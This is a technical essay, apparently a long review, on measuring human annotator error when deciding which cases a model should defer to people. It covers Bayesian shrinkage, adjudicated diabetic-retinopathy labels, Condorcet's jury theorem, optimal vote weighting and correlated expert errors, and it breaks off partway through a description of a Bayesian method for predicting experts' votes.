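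Guillot and colleagues broke each tie in favour of the scorer who agreed most with the others on that recording. Ties arose on 7.3% of the 30-second stretches from healthy sleepers and 9.9% of those from patients with sleep apnoea. They are likely to be concentrated on the hardest stretches, so the choice of tie rule matters most where scorers are least reliable. *Personalized Scorer Modeling* (2026) reports that, in the healthy group, all five scorers agreed on only 12% of the stretches of N1, the lightest stage of sleep, and just three agreed on 45%.

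### Shrinking the estimates

Holding out votes does nothing about sampling error. One way to reduce it is to combine the votes on a case with what other cases show about typical human error. The standard tool is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which describes how error probabilities vary between cases before anyone sees the votes. If d of m votes are wrong, the updated estimate is

(a + d) / (a + b + m)

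A Beta(a, b) prior works like a + b extra votes, of which a are wrong. Beta(2, 8) has a mean of 0.2 and counts as ten votes. With two wrong votes in five, the estimate is 4/15 ≈ 0.267 instead of the observed share of 0.4. With none wrong in five, it is 0.133 instead of 0. The prior has less effect on a larger panel, so 12 wrong votes in 30, also a share of 0.4, give an estimate of 0.35.

To choose a and b, we can look at how much the raw shares vary across cases. Some of that variation is real and some is sampling error. If every case has m votes, and the shares have mean μ and variance s², the real variance is

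V = (m × s² − μ(1 − μ)) / (m − 1)

and then a + b = μ(1 − μ)/V − 1, with a equal to μ times that total. Suppose that five votes per case give a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.0436. V is then about 0.0145, a + b is about 10, and the prior is roughly Beta(2, 8). Two thirds of the variance in the raw shares was noise, which is why the estimate for each case gives two thirds of the weight to the prior.

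The formula for V divides by m − 1, so it is undefined for cases with one vote. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on German TikTok, collected three labels each for 950 items in its main round and one label each for 3,800. It used Bayesian estimates based on the raw votes, rather than majority labels alone, to evaluate models against graded labels. In a dataset like this, an analyst could fit the prior to the items with three labels and apply it to the rest if the two groups are equally difficult. This condition fails in *CleanPatrick*, where the annotation platform added annotators until they reached a consensus, so the images with the most votes are the most ambiguous. A prior fitted only to those images would overestimate human error on the others.

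The method assumes that votes on a case are independent given its error probability, and that we know nothing else that distinguishes the case from those used to fit the prior. If one kind of case is harder, it needs its own prior. In the Davidson tweets, for example, dissent was far more common when the majority label was "hate speech", so a single prior would underestimate human error on those tweets.

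The calculation also assumes that d counts real mistakes. On average, there are fewer dissents from the majority label than real mistakes, so a prior fitted to dissents has the same own-vote bias. Where the correct label is unknown, the calculation should allow for the possibility that the majority is wrong. For example, if both labels are equally likely in advance and human error follows a Beta(2, 8) distribution, a three-to-two majority is wrong with probability 0.29. The expected human error on the case is then 0.286, compared with 0.267 if the majority is assumed to be right. This calculation is possible because the prior treats cases that most people get wrong as rare, about 2% of the total.

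If Beta(2, 8) is accurate, shrinkage lowers the typical error of a five-vote estimate from 0.17 to 0.10, but it makes estimates for unusual cases less accurate. For a case that people get wrong 60% of the time, the shrunken estimate averages only 0.33, so a system that relied on it could send people cases they usually get wrong.

### Choosing the cases with the lowest estimates

Suppose 1,000 cases all have a true human error of 0.3, and five people label each one. On about 168 of them, nobody makes a mistake. Anyone who selects these as the easy cases will estimate their error as zero, but the next person to label them will still be wrong about 30% of the time. Although each estimate was unbiased before the selection, the lowest estimates come from cases where the voters were lucky.

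Real differences between cases weaken the effect but don't remove it. If error probabilities follow Beta(2, 8), nobody errs on about 40% of the cases, and the true error on those averages 0.133. Suppose a model errs 10% of the time on every case, and people take any case on which their estimated error is lower. They take the 40% with no wrong votes, where their estimated error is zero, so the estimated team error is 6%. The true team error is 0.396 × 0.133 + 0.604 × 0.10 ≈ 11.3%, which is worse than the model alone. With the shrunken estimate of 0.133, every case would have gone to the model.

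The deferral rule that Okati and colleagues use can have the same problem, because it can pick a labelled case either because people are good at it or because its few voters were lucky. The effect should be weaker on new cases, which have no votes to distort the policy's choice. They say that choosing which cases to defer could be treated as estimation from noisy observations, and leave bounds on the resulting error to future work.

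Shrinkage corrects for the selection if the prior is right, because each estimate is then the average true error among all cases with the same votes. To check without relying on the prior, one can choose cases with one set of votes and measure human error on them with another. In the example with the model, fresh votes on the deferred cases would be wrong about 13% of the time, provided the correct labels came from something other than those votes.

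## Measuring experts against an adjudicated answer

An adjudicated label comes from experts who label a case separately and then discuss it until they agree. If the people being tested took no part in setting that label, scoring them against it has no own-vote bias. This scoring can also reveal cases that most of them get wrong.

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, describe adjudication for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,958 photographs of the back of the eye on a five-step scale from no disease to the most advanced form. They then reviewed every photograph they had graded differently, partly in live sessions, until all three agreed. The discussion changed the majority grade on 113 of the 1,813 photographs clear enough to grade, making it more severe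 on 97.

Patients with moderate or worse disease need to see a specialist. In adjudication, the three specialists graded 210 photographs as moderate or worse, but their majority vote had missed 25 of these (11.9%).

Adding more voters did not make the discussion unnecessary. Three general ophthalmologists also graded the same photographs, and the majority vote of all six doctors missed 32 of the 210 (15%). Individually, the doctors missed between 18% and 26%.

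### Mistakes that discussion does not catch

The specialists discussed only the photographs they disagreed on, so a photograph that all three misread in the same way kept its wrong grade. If their misses were independent, all three would miss about 1.2% of the eyes that needed a specialist, or two or three photographs in this set. The number could be much higher if they tended to miss the same cases, and this would not be detectable from the data.

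Other protocols have the same gap. In an Egyptian survey, *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy in patients with diabetes*, a grade was final if three ophthalmologists agreed on it, and only photographs on which they disagreed went to a senior consultant. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* goes further. When a model and a human grader agreed on a photograph that had not gone to adjudication, their shared grade became the reference, so neither could be counted as wrong on it.

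Shared training can produce this kind of agreement. Diabetic macular oedema is a swelling at the centre of the retina. Doctors cannot measure it on a flat photograph, so they look for hard exudates, small deposits that often accompany it. A three-dimensional scan (optical coherence tomography, or OCT) measures the thickness directly. *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs* (Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues, 2020) compared three retinal specialists' readings of about 1,000 photographs with OCT scans. The specialists flagged 82% to 85% of the eyes with swelling, but also 50% to 55% of the eyes without it.

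Discussion would probably not have helped much, since all three were applying the same rule. Yet the photographs contained more information. A model trained on the scan results flagged 85% of the swollen eyes and only 20% of the others from the photographs alone. Krause and colleagues also relied on hard exudates for their adjudicated labels of macular oedema, and list this as a key limitation.

High agreement between experts does not guarantee accuracy. In *Diabetic retinopathy screening in a high-latitude rural population of Northern Norway*, two graders agreed about macular oedema in 292 of 300 people, but photographs revealed only 70.3% of the cases that the scans found.

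Specialists can also agree on an answer for bad reasons. If two of them defer to a confident colleague, the colleague's measured error falls and theirs rises, regardless of who was right. In the retinopathy study, specialist C missed 18% of the moderate or worse cases, against about 25% for A and B. C may have been more accurate or more persuasive, and we can't determine which from the final grades. The three ophthalmologists' scores don't have this problem, because they took no part in the adjudication. Having a second panel adjudicate the same photographs would show how much the answer depends on who is on the panel, and Krause and colleagues suggest comparisons of this kind.

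Discussion sometimes changes the grading criteria. The specialists found the official boundaries between grades unclear and agreed on more precise ones as they went. Afterwards they said that they had been more exact than doctors usually are in practice. Part of a doctor's apparent error against such a reference therefore comes from a difference in definitions. For macular oedema, some specialists had initially counted deposits up to twice as far from the centre of the retina as the protocol allowed. Krause and colleagues dropped the specialists' individual grades for that condition from the later analyses.

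Adjudication is also expensive, so it is usually affordable for a test set but not for all the training data. The model in the same study learned from more than 1.6 million photographs, and the team adjudicated another 3,737 to tune it, equal to about 0.22% of the training set.

### Doctors and a model on the same photographs

The 2019 study by Raghu and colleagues, *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, used adjudicated photographs of this kind to measure doctors and a model image by image. It reduced the five grades to a yes-or-no decision, whether to refer the patient to a specialist. The human error on image i is then

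Pr[Hᵢ] = (1/nᵢ) × Σⱼ |hⱼ(xᵢ) − a(xᵢ)|

where nᵢ is the number of doctors who graded the image, hⱼ is 1 if doctor j would refer the patient and 0 if not, and a is the adjudicated decision in the same form. If nine of twelve doctors would refer a patient and the adjudicated decision is not to, the error is 9/12 = 75%.

The number of grades per image matters because the formula removes own-vote bias but not sampling error. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper from the same group, describes an adjudicated set with typically more than ten individual grades per image, mostly from specialists. If doctors err 5.5% of the time on an image, an error rate estimated from ten grades has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

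The model's error was harder to define. Its network gave each image a score between 0 and 1 for referral, but the scores of such networks are often poor estimates of probability. Raghu and colleagues therefore used only the order in which the scores ranked the images:

1. Draw one doctor's grade at random for each image, and count how many of these grades are referrals. Call this number R.
2. Let the model refer the R images with the highest scores.
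3. Check each of the model's decisions against the adjudicated one.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times. The model's error on an image is the share of rounds in which its decision was wrong.

For example, suppose an image has the 200th highest score and R is at least 200 in 30% of the rounds. The model then refers that patient in 30% of the rounds, so its error is 0.3 if the adjudicated decision is not to refer and 0.7 if it is to refer.

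This makes the comparison fair in one respect, since the model refers as many patients as the doctors do. But an image far from the cutoff always gets an error of exactly 0 or 1. Values in between come from chance variation in how many patients the sampled doctors refer, so an error of 0.3 does not mean the model is wrong on 30% of similar images.

By these measures, doctors had a lower error than the model on about 5% of the images. Overall, the error was roughly 5.5% for doctors, 4% for the model and 3.5% with the best division of the work between them.

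The last figure depends on how the study allocated the doctors' grades. It fixed the total number of grades and moved grades from the automated images to the rest. With a budget of one grade per image, automating half the images leaves two grades for each of the others. An image graded by doctors was referred if more than half of its grades were for referral, so a split between two doctors counted as no referral. The study does not show how much of the drop from 4% to 3.5% came from these second opinions.

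Some images seemed safe to automate even if a model's mistake is considered far worse than a doctor's. When Raghu and colleagues ranked the images by the model's own uncertainty, the model made no errors on the 35% it was least uncertain about. Ranking them by the predicted difference between human and model error raised this error-free share to 44%. However, a model with a true error rate of 0.4% would still make no errors on 800 images about 4% of the time. The researchers also used the test errors to find where each error-free group ended, which makes the result somewhat optimistic.

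The paper also repeats the analysis on images that had many grades but no adjudication. Half of the grades on each image set the reference, and the other half served as the doctors' answers. This avoids own-vote bias but not errors from mistakes that doctors share. Doctors did better than the model on about 10% of these images, and the model's error was about 10%, compared with 4% on the adjudicated images. The paper attributes the higher error to noisier labels. The images were different too, so the comparison does not show how much of the increase came from replacing adjudication with votes.

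### Disagreement as a proxy for error

The formula for human error requires several doctors' grades and an adjudicated answer. A new patient has neither, so Raghu and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict from the image whether doctors would disagree. They took training images with at least two grades, split the grades on each image into two equal groups, and reduced each group to a single decision. The training label was 1 if the two decisions differed and 0 if they matched, regardless of whether either was correct.

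If there are two possible answers and each doctor independently errs on an image with probability q, two doctors disagree with probability 2q(1 − q):

| Probability that a doctor errs | Probability that two doctors disagree |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.095 |
| 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 0.95 | 0.095 |

Disagreement rises with the error rate up to one half, then falls. Two doctors are no more likely to disagree about an image that 95% of doctors misread than about one that 95% read correctly. When everybody makes the same mistake, the training label is 0, and the network learns to rate similar images as easy for people.

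The predictor of the model's error makes this worse. It was trained on whether the model's decision matched the doctors' grades, which were again not adjudicated, so both predictors favour giving a doctor the images that all the doctors misread.

How much this matters depends on how many images have an error rate above one half. Below one half, a higher error rate always means more disagreement, so ranking images by disagreement also ranks them by error. Doctors were wrong only about 5.5% of the time on average in the adjudicated set, so most images there must have had error rates below one half.

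The 2018 paper tested the proxy directly. It scored disagreement as the probability that two randomly chosen grades of an image differ, and trained a model to predict whether this score was high. The cutoff was low enough that any split among two or three grades counted as high. The training label therefore depends partly on how many doctors graded the image. If each doctor independently errs 10% of the time on a yes-or-no question, two doctors split 18% of the time and three split 27%.

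One can also train a classifier to predict the doctors' grades and calculate disagreement from its output probabilities, but Raghu and colleagues prove that this overestimates disagreement, on average, when doctors have information that the classifier isn't given. Suppose two patients' photographs look the same, but their medical records lead every doctor to refer one patient and no doctor to refer the other. A classifier given only the photographs assigns referral a probability of 0.5 for both patients, which implies the most disagreement possible with two labels, even though the doctors agree about each patient. A model trained directly on disagreement predicts zero, because both examples have a disagreement score of zero.

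In the experiments, the direct method reached an AUC of 78.1%, slightly above the best classifier's 76.6%. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen high-disagreement image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low-disagreement one, so guessing gives 50%.

The same scores also predicted mistakes, which is more important for estimating error. On the adjudicated set, they identified images where the doctors' majority differed from the adjudicated grade with an AUC of 81.0%, or 86.2% for the decision to refer. Among photographs that the majority had graded as healthy, the AUC was 84.6%, so the model could often flag disease that most doctors had missed, although it was never trained on adjudicated grades. This is possible because a photograph that most of its graders got wrong may resemble others on which doctors disagreed. It would not work for a class of images that nearly everyone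 gets wrong, such as eyes with hard exudates but no swelling.

The 2018 paper also ranked the adjudicated images by case-level human error, meaning the share of individual grades on the five-step scale that differed from the adjudicated grade. The best direct model, working from the photograph alone, produced a ranking that correlated with this one at 0.676, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Raghu and colleagues also drew five doctors' grades per image and ranked the images by how often those grades differed from the adjudicated one, which gave a correlation of 0.675. The model's predictions were thus about as informative as five real grades checked against the adjudicated answer, though both rankings were well short of perfect.

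The 2019 study shows how the remaining prediction errors worsen the division of work between humans and the model. Its ideal ordering sorted the images by the actual difference between human and model error, which requires the adjudicated grades. Raghu and colleagues describe this ordering as significantly better than the predicted one, though they plot the results without giving a number for the gap. They suggest that improving the predictions of error might help more than further small gains in diagnostic accuracy.

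Some of that gap probably can't be closed. The ideal ordering used the doctors' grades to choose which images to give them, and the study then drew from those same grades to measure the doctors' accuracy. This favours images whose graders happened to be right, the same selection effect that makes the lowest error estimates too low.

The study also does not show how much predicting human error helped. Sorting images by the model's uncertainty alone already gave a lower error than the doctors or the model achieved on their own. Using the two trained predictors lowered the error further, but the study did not test the predictor of model error without the predictor of human error.

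### Recorded outcomes as the reference

Obermeyer (2023), a co-author of both papers, has criticised the use of human labels in medical AI, citing diabetic retinopathy as one example. He argues that a model trained on such labels learns to automate human judgement, including its bias and error. For heart disease, his group instead trains models to predict whether a catheter examination finds a blocked coronary artery.

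A test result doesn't depend on what most doctors believe, but it exists only for patients someone decided to test. Obermeyer puts the untested share at 98% to 99%. Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 patients and sends 20 for the test, of whom ten have a blockage, while another ten patients with blockages go home untested. The doctor has made ten false alarms and missed ten blockages, an error rate of 2%. The recorded results would show an error rate of 50% and no missed blockages.

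An outcome can also be complete but measure something different from what the expert was judging. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. To advise them, a model predicts whether the child will be removed from the home, but the workers are trying to judge whether the child is at risk. If an investigation leads to support that makes the home safe, the child stays there, and the worker's correct decision to investigate looks like an error.

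Outcomes are therefore a good reference for human error when they record what the expert was asked to judge, are available whatever the expert decided, and are not affected by the decision. The OCT scans come close to meeting these conditions, because every eye in the comparison had a scan and the specialists' grades could not affect the scan.

### Labels from experts who agree

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using experts' decisions as labels where the experts are consistent, and recorded outcomes elsewhere. Their data had only one decision per case, so they could not measure agreement directly. Instead, they trained a model to predict the decision and looked for cases where its confidence was at least 95%.

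High confidence might reflect the habits of one worker who handles most calls of a certain kind, such as those that come in at night. To check for this, the method estimates how much each prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more. It keeps a case if no worker's decisions would noticeably change the prediction, or if the influence is spread over several workers whose decisions mostly shift the prediction in the same direction.

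The researchers applied this to 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014. A model trained only on removals was poor at prioritising cases in which investigators later confirmed the allegations or the family received services. A model trained on the workers' decisions was better at this but much worse at predicting removals. A model trained on the combined labels was considerably more precise on the confirmed and service cases than the model trained on removals, and it still predicted removals well.

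These labels are meant for training models and are unsuitable for measuring the workers' own errors. In the consistent cases, the worker's decision becomes the label, so the measured human error is always zero, as it is with any panel of one annotator.

Even for training, the method helps only if the experts' consistent decisions are closer to the real goal than the outcomes are, and this cannot be checked from the data. De-Arteaga and colleagues illustrate this by simulating experts who decide which emergency patients need priority. When the experts made mistakes on one group of patients but judged the others well, the combined labels gave an AUC of about 0.86 for real need, compared with 0.80 for outcomes alone. When every expert turned away every woman, the combined labels gave 0.60, because the method treated the experts' shared prejudice as expertise.

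In that last simulation, switching from outcomes to the combined labels changed the gap between men's and women's selection rates by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the simulations where the bias was less uniform. A large change can be a sign that the experts share a bias, but it can also be a legitimate correction, so someone who knows the field still has to judge whether the experts agree for good reasons.

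## When the majority vote gives the correct label

Adjudicated answers are expensive and suitable recorded outcomes are rare, so the majority label often has to serve as the correct one. The usual argument for trusting it makes five assumptions:

- A correct label exists.
- On each case, an annotator is more likely to be right than wrong.
- Errors are conditionally independent. Once we know the correct label, learning that Ana got the case wrong doesn't change the probability that Ben did.
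- Annotators are about equally reliable.
- No label is much more common than the others.

Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of a correct answer the main metaphysical assumption behind this argument. If people are judging how funny a joke is, a vote shows what most of them think, but there may be no correct answer. Better-than-chance accuracy and independence allow a majority to be more accurate than one person. Equal reliability and balanced labels affect whether another way of combining the same votes would be more accurate still.

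### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a case has two possible labels, and an odd number m of annotators each label it correctly with probability p, independently of one another. The probability that k particular annotators are right and the rest are wrong is p^k × (1 − p)^(m−k). There are C(m, k) ways to choose which k people are right, and the majority is right whenever k is at least (m + 1)/2. Adding up these possibilities gives

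P(majority right) = Σ C(m, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(m−k), for k from (m + 1)/2 to m

If three annotators are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784. With five such annotators, it is 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

| One annotator | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
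| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 87.4% |
| 55% | 57.5% | 59.3% | 60.8% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 12.6% |

Going from three votes to five can change the majority only if the first three split two to one. At 70% accuracy, the two new votes correct a wrong majority with probability 0.189 × 0.49 ≈ 0.093, when both are right, and overturn a correct one with probability 0.441 × 0.09 ≈ 0.040, when both are wrong. The difference is the gain of 5.3 percentage points in the majority vote's accuracy. If annotators are wrong more often than right, the extra votes lower that accuracy, as in the bottom row.

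The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785. If p is above one half, the majority's accuracy rises with every two votes added and approaches 100%. This is because, by the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes in a big enough panel settles close to p, which is more than half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) nevertheless rejects as untenable the idea that huge groups are infallible, and traces the problem to the theorem's premises.

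### When no other rule does better

Condorcet's theorem compares a majority with one person, so it doesn't show whether counting every vote equally is the best way to use the votes. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, compare majority voting with a rule that has the lowest possible expected error under 0-1 loss. That rule uses the true frequency of each label and the true rate at which annotators make each kind of mistake to pick the most probable label for each case given the votes.

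Suppose there are two labels, an odd number of votes, and one error rate q, below one half, that applies to every annotator and both labels. Purificato and colleagues prove that majority voting then picks the same label as the best possible rule on every case exactly when

q < ν < 1 − q

where ν is the frequency of either label among the cases.

Suppose 5% of patients have a disease, and doctors err with probability q = 10% on sick and healthy patients alike. Before anyone votes, the odds that a patient is sick are 5 to 95, or 1/19. Each vote for "sick" multiplies the odds by (1 − q)/q = 9, and each vote for "healthy" divides them by 9. In a two-to-one vote for "sick", two opposing votes cancel and one factor of 9 remains, so the odds are 9/19 and the probability that the patient is sick is 32%. A one-vote majority makes a label more likely than not only if (1 − q)/q exceeds the initial odds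 against that label. This requires the label's frequency to exceed q, but here only 5% of patients are sick and q is 10%.

The best rule for three doctors is therefore to call a patient sick only if all three do. Among 1,000 patients, of whom 50 are sick, the two rules make these mistakes on average:

| Rule | Sick patients missed | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 1.4 | 26.6 | 28.0 |
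| All three must agree | 13.6 | 1.0 | 14.5 |

The best rule halves the number of errors but misses more than a quarter of the sick patients. This count treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is more than about 2.1 times as bad as a false alarm, the majority vote does better, so a clinic might well prefer it.

The condition depends on how strong the evidence from a one-vote majority is, so adding votes doesn't change it. But more votes make one-vote majorities rarer, so with five doctors the best rule's advantage in accuracy falls from 1.35 percentage points to 0.4.

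The majority vote can be the best possible rule and still be wrong much of the time. When both labels are equally common, it is the best rule for any annotator error rate below one half. If annotators err 49% of the time, a majority of three is right on only 51.5% of cases, but no other rule could do better with those votes.

For more than two labels, Purificato and colleagues give a condition only for the case where everyone has the same error rate and mistakes fall evenly on the wrong labels. With C labels, majority voting is then optimal if no label is more than (C − 1)(1 − q)/q times as common as another. In the Davidson tweets, the majority label was "offensive" about 15 times as often as "hate speech", so q would have to be below about 12%. The average dissent on those tweets was about 11%, and own-vote bias makes that figure too low. A tweet with two votes for "hate speech" and one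 for "offensive" may therefore be more likely to be merely offensive. (This is a rough calculation, since mistakes on those tweets do not fall evenly and the label frequencies come from the same votes.)

### Different error rates for each label

Doctors may recognise healthy patients more reliably than sick ones. Let a be the probability that a doctor is right about a healthy patient, and b the probability for a sick one, both above one half. Majority voting then matches the best possible rule exactly when

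K / √R < (frequency of sick) / (frequency of healthy) < K × √R

where K = [a(1 − a) / (b(1 − b))]^(m/2) and R = ab / ((1 − a)(1 − b)). If a and b are equal, K is 1 and the condition reduces to the simpler one.

Whether majority voting is optimal now depends on the number of votes m. Suppose doctors are right about 90% of healthy patients and 70% of sick ones, and the two groups are equally large, so the ratio in the middle is 1. With three votes, the bounds are 0.06 and 1.29, so majority voting is optimal. With five votes, the bounds are 0.03 and 0.55, and majority voting is no longer optimal because the ratio is above the upper bound.

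This happens because false alarms are rare. The probability that exactly two of five votes are for "sick" is 0.073 for a healthy patient and 0.132 for a sick one, so a split of two votes for "sick" and three for "healthy" is evidence that the patient is sick. The best rule calls a patient sick after at least two votes for "sick", which raises accuracy from the majority vote's 91.4% to 94.4%.

### Checking the condition without known answers

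The condition depends on error rates and label frequencies that nobody knows in advance. Purificato and colleagues show how to check it from the votes:

1. Estimate the annotators' error rates from how often they agree with each other, which is possible without reference labels if they are better than chance.
2. Use these rates to correct the observed label frequencies. If doctors err 10% of the time in both directions and 14% of their votes are "sick", the true frequency is (0.14 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20) = 5%.
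3. Check that the ratio of frequencies lies between the two bounds, with enough room to spare to cover errors in the estimates.

If the data pass, the condition holds with probability at least 1 − 2γ − 2e^(−ε²N). Here N is the number of cases, ε is the largest error in the estimated confusion matrix that the margin in step 3 allows for, and γ is the probability that the actual error exceeds ε.

In simulations, this strict check often failed to confirm that majority voting was optimal when it was. Without the margin, the check was usually right, but it passed one set of 5,000 simulated cases that should have failed. The estimation method had put annotators' accuracy at 71% on both labels, when it was 55% on one and 80% on the other. Majority voting was right on 69.5% of those cases, and the best possible rule was right on 77.6%.

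The check also assumes that annotators make errors independently. If they all make the same mistake, their agreement lowers the estimated error rates.

Purificato and colleagues tested the condition itself on four simulated datasets:

| Label frequencies | Annotator accuracy on each label | Condition | Majority vote | Best possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 90%, 90% | Holds | 97.1% | 97.1% |
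| 30%, 70% | 60%, 75% | Holds | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| 20%, 80% | 70%, 70% | Fails | 78.6% | 84.1% |
| 90%, 10% | 60%, 90% | Fails | 67.8% | 91.5% |

In both datasets where the condition fails, giving every case that dataset's more common label would be correct more often than the majority vote.

On real data the researchers had to estimate the error rates from cases with known answers, so their "best possible" rule is only approximate. In a collection of 500 cases with 20 votes each, the two labels were almost equally common and the estimated accuracy was 64% on both. As the theory predicts, the two rules chose the same label on every case, and they were right 94.2% of the time. But twenty independent annotators who are each right 64% of the time would produce a correct majority on only about 90% of cases, so either the 64% estimate was too low or the votes did not follow the model.

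The condition failed on another collection of 2,040 cases with five votes each, where 78.3% had the same correct label. Majority voting was right on 74.0% of cases and the estimated best rule on 78.4%. The annotators' estimated accuracies were 58% and 51%. At those rates, even all five votes for the rarer label would not outweigh its rarity, so the best rule amounts to always choosing the common label.

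### Weighting annotators by reliability

If one annotator is much more reliable than the others, weighting their votes equally wastes information. Suppose an expert is right 95% of the time and four novices are each right 60% of the time. A majority of the five is right on 80.4% of cases, which is worse than the expert alone.

Nitzan and Paroush worked out the best weights in 1981. For two equally common labels and independent errors, an annotator who is right with probability p should have a weight of

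log(p / (1 − p))

and the label with the larger total wins. The formula comes from the same reasoning as the rare-disease example. Each vote multiplies the odds of a label by p/(1 − p), and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds. If one label is more common, its total starts with a bonus equal to the logarithm of the initial odds.

In natural logarithms, the expert's weight is 2.94 and each novice's is 0.41, so the expert outvotes all four novices together. An annotator who is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one who is right 30% of the time has a negative weight, because the opposite of their answer is right 70% of the time.

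Votes don't need weights when annotators differ only moderately in reliability. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 80% of the time. The first annotator's odds of being right are 9 to 1. The other two have odds of 4 to 1 each, which multiply to 16 to 1 when they agree. They should therefore outvote the first, as they do under majority voting, and the majority is right on 92.8% of cases. If the two are right only 70% of the time, their combined odds are about 5.4 to 1. The best rule is then to always follow the stronger annotator, which gives the right label on 90% of cases, compared with 86.8% for the majority. Purificato and colleagues likewise find that their condition still applies on average over possible panels if annotators' accuracies vary only slightly around a shared value.

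The weights require a good estimate of each person's accuracy, which usually has to come from the same votes. They also assume that this accuracy is the same on every case.

### Cases that most people get wrong

Suppose instead that all annotators are equally good but the cases differ in difficulty. Each annotator is right 95% of the time on three quarters of the cases. The rest are misleading, like a joke that reads as hate speech, and each annotator is right on only 30% of those. Each annotator's overall accuracy is 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 30% = 78.75%.

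Someone who knew only this average, which is well above one half, might expect a large panel's majority vote to be almost always correct. The table compares that expectation with the majority's actual accuracy, assuming that annotators err independently on any given case.

| Votes per case | Predicted from the average accuracy | Actual accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.8% | 78.8% |
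| 3 | 88.4% | 79.9% |
| 5 | 93.2% | 79.0% |
| 7 | 95.9% | 78.1% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 75.0% |

With unlimited annotators, the majority vote is right on every easy case and wrong on every misleading one. Three votes are slightly more accurate than one because they correct slips on easy cases, but by seven votes the losses on misleading cases outweigh this gain.

The estimate of human error is also too low. With a large panel, about 30% of annotators dissent on a misleading case, but the true human error is 70%. Over the whole dataset, the estimated human error is 11.25% and the true figure is 21.25%. Suppose a model is right on half of the misleading cases. It disagrees with the majority label on half of them, so its estimated error is 50%, compared with 30% for people. The deferral rule therefore sends these cases to people, which raises the true error from 50% to 70%.

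The theorem requires annotators to make independent errors and to be competent, meaning right more often than not, on the same set of cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between these two requirements. Annotators who never talk to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they see the same evidence and have learned the same concepts. Their errors become independent only when we hold these common causes fixed, which means looking at one narrow kind of case at a time, such as "a joke whose key word looks like an insult". But on some of these kinds, most people are wrong. People are plausibly right more often than not across a broad mixture of cases, but their errors across that mixture are not independent.

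A weaker assumption, which avoids part of this problem, is that for every kind of case on which annotators are right 30% of the time, there is a kind at least as common on which they are right 70% of the time, and likewise for 40% and 60% and every other pair that adds up to 100%. By symmetry, the majority's accuracies on two matching kinds also add up to 100%, whatever the size of the panel. Across equal numbers of cases of each kind, adding votes therefore raises accuracy on one kind as much as it lowers it on the other. On all the remaining cases, annotators are right at least half the time, so adding votes never lowers accuracy. Larger panels are then at least as accurate as smaller ones, though they can still be wrong.

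The example in the table fails this test because it has no 70% cases to balance the 30% ones. Its average accuracy of 78.75% does not rule out harm from adding votes. Predicting whether a bigger panel would help requires some idea of how accuracy is distributed across cases, and therefore correct labels for at least a sample.

### The effective number of votes

In the same example, learning that Ana was wrong about a case raises the probability that Ben was also wrong from 21% to 59%, because her error suggests that the case is misleading. Across the dataset, the correlation between their errors is 0.47, even though neither influenced the other.

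If the errors of any two annotators have correlation ρ, the variance of the share of wrong votes is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent errors. The panel's vote share is therefore only as precise as one from a smaller independent panel of

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

votes. With five votes and a correlation of 0.25, this is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.25) = 2.5. However many people vote, the number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 4 here. With a correlation of 0.47, five votes are worth about 1.7 and an unlimited number about 2.1.

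*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how many independent votes a group of human votes is worth, using three collections of short texts with 100 human labels on each item. Annotators judged either how two sentences relate or which of two explanations was more plausible. Ten human votes were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.16 and 0.08. These correlations may be too low because the reference label was the majority vote of the same 100 people, so an item that most of them misjudged counts as one that most of them got right.

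The effective number of votes measures the precision of the vote share and should not be plugged into Condorcet's formula, because two datasets can have the same effective number of votes and very different majority-vote accuracy. This can happen even when annotators in both datasets are right 70% of the time on average and their errors have a correlation of 0.25. In the first dataset, all annotators give the same answer on a quarter of the cases, and that answer is right 70% of the time. On the other cases, each annotator is independently right with probability 0.7. The majority vote of a very large panel is then right on 92.5% of cases. In the second dataset, annotators are right 93% of the time on half the cases and 47% of the time on the rest, so the majority vote of a very large panel is right on only 50% of cases.

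### Predicting what correlated experts will say

When experts' answers are correlated, a few of them can be enough to predict the rest. Kelly, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers*, use this to save experts' time. Their example is a hospital that would like five radiologists to label every X-ray but can't afford it. Their method asks some of the experts and predicts which label would win if all of them voted:

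1. A classifier trained beforehand gives a probability for each label.
2. The method assumes that each expert also has a set of label probabilities, which nobody observes directly. On a log-odds scale, the experts' and the classifier's probabilities follow a joint normal distribution, whose correlations describe who tends to agree with whom. The method learns these as votes come in.
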